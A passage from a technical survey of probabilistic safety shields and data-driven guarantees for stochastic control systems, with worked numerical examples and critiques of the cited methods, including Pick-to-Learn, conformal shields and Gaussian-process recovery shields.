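Testing every step separately leaves some of the allowance unused. Suppose a controller on the walk from 0 to 10 can also choose a step that goes up with probability 0.6, which raises the average of x/10 by 0.02. With η = 0.2 and a start at 1, the permitted rise over ten steps is 0.1, or c = 0.01 per step, so the shield blocks every such action. If the shield instead kept a running total of the average rises and falls, it would allow five of these steps, which bring the total to 0.1, and each step equally biased downwards would subtract 0.02 from the total. The guarantee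 would stay the same, by the argument for adding up extra risks in the Safe-visor example, with B in place of the advisor's violation probability.

Because the certificate does not depend on time, the shield also penalizes every upward-biased step at position 3 with six steps left, even though no action can lead to 10 in the remaining steps.

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, argue that conditions on the average alone can be conservative, and they limit a probability directly. Their function h is at least 0 on safe states and negative on bad ones. In every safe state there has to be an input for which

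P(h(next state) ≥ α · h(current state)) ≥ 1 − p,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how fast the system may approach the border. If the controller always uses such inputs, the probability of a violation within H steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ. Like c, p has to be very small for a long run. The bound also counts every failure of the condition as a violation, even if h merely drops faster than α allows and stays positive.

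Computing this probability requires the full distribution of the noise. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance, Mestres and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with those two values. This can be expensive. Suppose a vehicle has to stay on one side of a line, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the controller can always bring the expected next position at least 0.4 inside the line. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of crossing to 1/17 per step, which gives a bound of 0.45 over ten steps. If the noise is known to be normal, the probability per step is about 0.00003 and the bound is 0.0003. (Mestres and colleagues also give conditions based on samples of the noise.)

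At run time, the condition becomes a constraint in an optimisation that chooses the input. The optimisation is fast if the constraint is convex, as it is with Cantelli's inequality when h at the next state depends linearly on the input. For many nonlinear systems the constraint isn't convex, and the shield may fail to find a permitted input in time even if one exists.

All these filters rely on the model of the noise. Giacobbe and colleagues propose a monitor that checks during operation whether a certificate still falls as it should, without blocking any actions. In their example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target at each step, or slips back by the same distance with probability 0.25. The monitor bets imaginary money against the certificate, and its expected wealth can't grow as long as the certificate is valid. If it stakes half its money at each step, a slip multiplies its wealth by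 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875, so its expected wealth stays constant if the robot slips as often as the model assumes.

If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth has grown a hundredfold, then by Ville's inequality the probability of a false alarm while the certificate is valid is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. On a slope so steep that the robot slips at every step, a monitor that has just started would raise the alarm after 15 slips. A small increase in slipping takes much longer to detect, and until the alarm is raised, the robot runs under a guarantee that no longer holds.

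## Guarantees computed from data

The monitor of the last section started from a model in which the robot slips with probability 0.25. In practice an engineer has to estimate such a number from recorded steps, and the recording may be misleading by chance. The guarantee then has two layers: with confidence 1 − β over the data, the violation probability of the controlled system is at most the certified bound. If D is the data set and p(D) is the true violation probability of the controller built from it,

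P(p(D) ≤ bound(D)) ≥ 1 − β.

The outer probability runs over the data sets the engineer might have collected. (β is a plain number here, unrelated to the function β(s) in the risk-budget shield.)

The guarantee needs both a violation probability and a confidence level. Even if unlimited data revealed the probabilities exactly, noise in the machine could still cause a violation. With finite data, the estimate itself can be wrong by chance. For example, 300 quadrotor flights without a violation would confirm a violation probability below 0.01 with only 95% confidence, because a less safe quadrotor could also pass that test.

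The probability of a violation over data and run combined is at most β plus the bound. This sum combines two risks that differ in practice, because the noise is sampled anew in every run but the data are sampled only once. Suppose 10,000 vehicles share one controller and each makes one trip a day, with a bound of 0.001 per trip and β = 0.05. If the bound is valid, at most ten vehicles a day will break the rule on average. But there is a probability of up to 0.05 that the bound is wrong for all 10,000.

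### What sampling costs

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest price list. If an event with probability p occurs in a share p̂ of N independent samples, then with confidence 1 − β

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(ln(2/β) / (2N)).

At 99% confidence, 1,000 samples give a margin of about 0.051, and 100,000 give 0.0051. With the same number of samples, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% widens the margin by only 65%.

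These margins accumulate over a run. Suppose the engineer of the delivery cart has 1,000 samples of each action in each state, and the observed frequencies equal the true ones. Slow driving in the clear state never made the cart fall, but the data are consistent with a fall probability of up to 0.051. The recursion with the most dangerous probabilities gives a bound of 0.101 for two steps, although V_min is 0.001, so the cart fails its test at η = 0.1. With 100,000 samples of each action in each state, the bound drops to 0.011.

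Knowing the physics helps more. If the engineer knows that a slow cart in the clear state cannot fall in one step, 1,000 samples are enough to give a bound of 0.007.

Hoeffding's inequality is also loose for rare events. For an event that never occurred in 1,000 samples, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives an upper limit of 0.0053 at the same confidence, about a tenth of Hoeffding's.

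A model has many transition probabilities, and the intervals for all of them have to be right at once. The DC motor's grid has about 100 million transitions (1,601 states, 40 inputs and 1,601 next states). If each interval had 99% confidence, about a million could be wrong. The union bound says that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, so the engineer gives each interval an error probability of β divided by 100 million. For 1,000 samples, this widens the margin from 0.051 to 0.11, a modest increase for so many intervals. The sampling is a greater burden, because every pair of state and input needs its own 1,000 samples, 64 million in all.

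### Learned interval models

Regression avoids sampling every pair separately, because a measurement at one state also informs the estimates at neighbouring states. Reed and Lahijanian built their 2024 shield this way. They pass the state through a neural network, then use Gaussian process regression to predict the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. The error limits assume that the unknown dynamics are smooth in a precise sense, with a known bound on their complexity. The resulting interval MDP accounts for regression error, cell size and noise.

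Their construction merges the two layers. If the error limit for each of two state variables holds with 99% confidence, the lower limit on a transition probability is multiplied by 0.99², and every upper limit is at least the remaining 0.02. This treats a bad regression as something that can happen anew at each step, although the regression is either good or bad for the whole run. Taken literally, the construction also gives the transition into an unsafe cell a positive upper limit at each step, so the worst-case violation probability over unlimited time is 1. The published shields for unlimited time probably depend on a confidence so high that the remainder rounded to zero, or on value iteration that stopped early. Keeping β outside the model avoids the problem.

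To find the permitted actions, the algorithm computes the highest violation probability that any allowed controller could reach, removes actions that lead to p or more, and repeats. If a state would lose all its actions, it keeps the least dangerous. The result can't be maximally permissive for the limit on the whole run, although Reed and Lahijanian call it that. In the five-state model of Heck and colleagues with p = 0.6, the algorithm removes the reckless action on both sides, although allowing it on one side would give a total violation probability of only 0.5.

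In a system with two state variables and p = 0.05, a million simulated runs of 1,000 steps each produced no violation under the shield. In a spacecraft simulation with 35 actions and 125,000 samples for each mode of operation, the shield guaranteed safety for the next two one-minute steps in 59.6% of the model's states. Under random commands, all 1,000 simulated satellites survived ten orbits with the shield, and none did without it. For the specification "remain safe for all time", the algorithm found no safe action. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that their state variables left out too much, such as the direction the reaction wheels spin. The experiments compared shielded and unshielded systems, so they don't show how close the shields came to V_min.

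### Embedding the whole distribution

In *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) constrain the distribution of the next state as a whole, rather than each transition probability separately as in an interval model. They choose a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is largest when x and y coincide, and average k(·, y) over the distribution of the next state y. The resulting function, called the conditional mean embedding, represents the distribution, and the distance between two embeddings measures how far apart their distributions are.

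The finite model is an uncertain MDP. For each cell and input, it allows every distribution over next cells whose embedding lies within ε of the learned embedding. This ε is the sum of the errors from learning, from treating all points in a cell alike, and from moving each next state to the centre of its cell. The robust recursion solves a convex optimisation problem for each cell and input at every step.

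For smooth dynamics and N samples at each of M grid points, they prove a learning error of at most

(σ_f/σ_l) · (L·h + √(1/N) + √(2 ln(M/β)/N)),

where σ_f and σ_l are the height and width of the kernel, L limits how fast the dynamics vary with the state, and h is the grid spacing. The union bound appears as ln M. At 99% confidence, going from one point to 1,000 enlarges the last term by 58%.

The experiment requires a room's temperature to stay between 19 and 22 degrees for 15 steps and uses 7,000 samples for each control input. The table gives averages over the starting states, converted to violation probabilities.

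| Cells | Certified bound | Violations in simulation | Time to compute the controller, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.936 | 0.009 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.388 | 0.011 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.288 | 0.010 | 220 |

Even the finest grid gives a bound about 29 times the simulated value. Increasing the number of cells from 100 to 1,000 cut the bound by more than half, even though the learning error rose from 0.023 to 0.035. The improvement therefore came from the smaller cells, which means that a good part of the slack was due to cell size rather than the data.

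The reported learning errors are all smaller than the term with √(1/N) alone, which is 0.12 for the published kernel (σ_f = 10, σ_l = 1) and N = 7,000. The experiment therefore seems to rely on the more general assumption that some valid error limit is known. If so, the stated confidence depends on that assumption being correct.

Gracia and Lahijanian compare their method with an earlier kernel method that has no formal guarantee. With 1,000 cells, the earlier method's controller broke the rule in 39% of simulated runs. They do not compare either controller with the best possible one.

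### Certifying the finished controller

All these methods first learn a model that is valid everywhere and then derive one number from it. But the engineer only needs the number. Pick-to-Learn, described by Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, estimates the violation probability of a whole run directly. The data are N independent recordings, each with a starting state and the noise of a complete run. The method needs equations or a simulator to replay each recording under a new controller. It works as follows:

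1. Start with some controller and an empty training list.
2. Replay all recordings that are not on the list. If the controller satisfies the rule in every one of them, stop.
3. Otherwise add the recording that the controller handles worst, design a new controller from the list, and return to step 2.

If the list ends with k recordings, the certified bound is the solution ε between k/N and 1 of

(β/N) · Σ [C(m, k) / C(N, k)] · (1 − ε)^−(N−m) = 1,

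where the sum runs from m = k to N − 1 and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With 1,000 recordings and 99% confidence, the bound is about 0.006 for an empty list and 0.039 for a list of 20. A short list earns a low bound because the controller then handles hundreds of recordings that played no part in its design.

The controller can be designed by any method, including training a neural network, and the proof does not require knowing the noise distribution. Errors do not accumulate over the horizon, because each recording counts as a single sample however many steps it has. However, the bound holds only for new runs from the same distribution of starting states and noise, and only for the resulting controller, so any retraining requires a new certificate.

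Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on a drone that must reach a target within 64 steps while avoiding obstacles. They compared it with a learned interval model that used Clopper–Pearson limits, both at a confidence of 99.2%. With 50 recordings, the average certified bound on the violation probability was below 0.36 for Pick-to-Learn and 0.62 for the interval model. Pick-to-Learn used the same kind of interval model to design the controller, but with a confidence setting of only 0.5, because its guarantee did not depend on the model. Pick-to-Learn also produced better controllers, especially when there were few recordings.

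In a test on a simple linear system with 128 recordings, the controller had to keep a cost below a threshold. The certified bound on the risk averaged 0.294, and the actual risk averaged 0.164. The bound was therefore 1.8 times the actual risk, an unusually small factor, but small factors are easier to reach when the risk is this large. PAC-Bayes, an established method that certifies a distribution over controllers, gave a bound of 0.353 and an actual risk of 0.179. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", another name for the two-layer statement.) Paccagnan and colleagues estimated the actual risks by simulation. Their controller had two parameters with 100 possible values each, so simulating all 10,000 combinations would also have shown how close the chosen controller came to the best in its class.

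### Safety without a deadline

Recordings of finite runs don't show what happens after the runs end. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) provide infinite-time safety guarantees for systems whose equations are known and whose noise has an unknown distribution but stays within a known bounded set. These systems have no free input, so any controller must already be part of the equations.

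They prove that a run can stay safe forever with positive probability, from at least one starting state, exactly when the safe set contains a robust invariant set. From such a set, no permitted noise can ever drive the system out. The engineer computes it from the equations alone. The data are needed only for the way there: a certificate has to grow by a fixed factor at every step until the run reaches the invariant set. If the certificate has m adjustable coefficients and

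M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + m)

noise samples satisfy the growth condition in all states outside the invariant set, then with confidence 1 − β each step fails with probability at most ε. One noise sample tests all those states at once, so no union bound over cells is necessary. Halving ε doubles the number of samples instead of quadrupling it.

If the journey takes at most K steps, the run stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. For ε = 0.03, the violation probability is at most 0.03 for K = 1, 0.14 for K = 5 and 0.37 for K = 15. This bound stops growing after arrival. With an earlier finite-time method that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, the guaranteed probability of safety keeps falling by 3% per step and is almost zero after 100 steps.

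In their first example, the largest robust invariant set covers 10% of the safe disc, and the certified region covers 87%. The noise can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 but nearly always stays within 0.2 of zero, so planning for the worst case excludes most of the disc because of values that hardly ever occur.

The bound gap can be large, as in the same example. For a run that starts at (0.45, 0), the certified bound is 0.059, but the true violation probability is below one in a million. This is because, under the published equations, the run enters the invariant set in one step unless the noise exceeds about 0.34, nearly five standard deviations. Most of the gap comes from the choice of ε. At 99.9% confidence, ε = 0.03 requires about 1,530 samples here, and a hundred times as many would lower the bound to about 0.0006.

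Wu and colleagues compared how much of the safe set each method certifies on nine benchmark systems. Their method certified more than the two worst-case methods in every system, even counting only states with a certified bound of 0.2 or less. They knew the largest robust invariant set exactly in two of the systems, but they did not compute the true safety probabilities.

### Shields that learn while the machine runs

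A shield can use the new data that a learned controller produces at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from a linear backup controller and a region in which it provably keeps the machine. When the learned controller proposes an action, a Gaussian process predicts what happens if the machine executes it and the backup then takes over for N steps. The shield allows the action if, with probability at least 1 − ε_t, the machine stays safe and returns to the region. New measurements make the predictions less uncertain, so the shield needs to intervene less often.

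If the tolerances ε_t add up to η, the violation probability over the whole run is at most η. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, each step may have a tolerance of 0.00001. Such a small tolerance is workable for normally distributed errors, for the same reason that a very small δ is workable in the finite abstraction. Checking a probability this small by simulation would take about 300,000 runs without a violation for each proposed action, so Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the spread of the predictions analytically.

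The sum probably overstates the risk considerably. Predictions made at neighbouring steps cover almost the same future, so the union bound counts one rare gust of wind several times. For runs without a deadline, the paper suggests tolerances of η/((t + 1)²π²), which add up to only η/6, so each could be six times larger and still satisfy the theorem.

The guarantee depends on the Gaussian process being well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall outside its predicted ranges no more often than they should. The method also approximates the distribution after each step by a normal one, which adds further error when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear. Goodall and Belardinelli report no violations on their control tasks and better rewards than other safe-learning methods. They rank the learners against each other but don't measure how far each is from V_min.

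In adaptive shields with parametric proofs, a design from 2025, the engineer proves safety once with some quantity left as a parameter, and the shield fills in the current learned estimate. Suppose the proof says that a cart may approach an edge at speed v if v² ≤ 2·a·d, where d is the distance left and a is a deceleration its brakes are guaranteed to reach. With a = 2 m/s² and 8 metres left, the shield allows 5.7 m/s. If measurements later support a = 4 m/s², it allows 8 m/s under the same proof.

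Such a shield must account for looking at the data repeatedly. If it updates its estimate 100 times, each with 99% confidence, the union bound on the probability of at least one error is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowed error probability β equally among the updates restores 99% confidence overall but widens Hoeffding's margin by about 37%.

### When the shield cannot see the state

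The shield described so far is given the machine's true state. If a neural network instead estimates the state from camera images, the shield may apply a correct rule to the wrong state. The conformal shield of 2025 replaces the single estimate with a set of possible states and allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set.

The set comes from conformal prediction. The engineer takes images that the network was not trained on and whose true states are known, and gives each a score that is high when the network assigned a low probability to the true state. For a new image, the set contains all states whose score is no higher than a threshold taken from these scores. If the threshold is the highest of 1,000 scores, a formula from Paccagnan and colleagues gives 99% confidence that the set misses the true state with probability at most 0.0046. This assumes that the new images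 come from the same distribution as the scored ones.

That guarantee covers only one step. Over 100 steps, the union bound allows a probability of up to 0.46 that at least one miss occurs, and the engineer must add the risk that remains even when the shield has the true state. Keeping the probability of a miss below 0.01 for the whole run would take about 46,000 calibration images. The true probability of a miss depends on how the errors cluster. If each step misses with probability 0.05 and the errors are independent, 40% of ten-step runs contain a miss. If the errors all come from bad light that lasts a whole run, only 5% of runs contain a miss, but those runs have one at every step. A miss does not necessarily cause a violation, since the permitted action may still be safe in the true state.

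Allowing fewer misses makes the sets larger and the shield more restrictive. If a cart might be at either the left or the right edge, steering away from one edge could drive it off the other, so the shield may have no action that is safe in both cases. It then needs a fallback, such as stopping, which the engineer has to verify separately.

Calibrating on whole runs avoids multiplying a per-step miss probability by the number of steps. The engineer assigns each recorded run the highest score from any of its steps. With 1,000 such runs, the probability of any miss in a new run is at most 0.0046. However, the recordings have to come from the controller and shield that will be used, and changing the threshold changes what the shield allows, and therefore where the machine goes and which images it receives.
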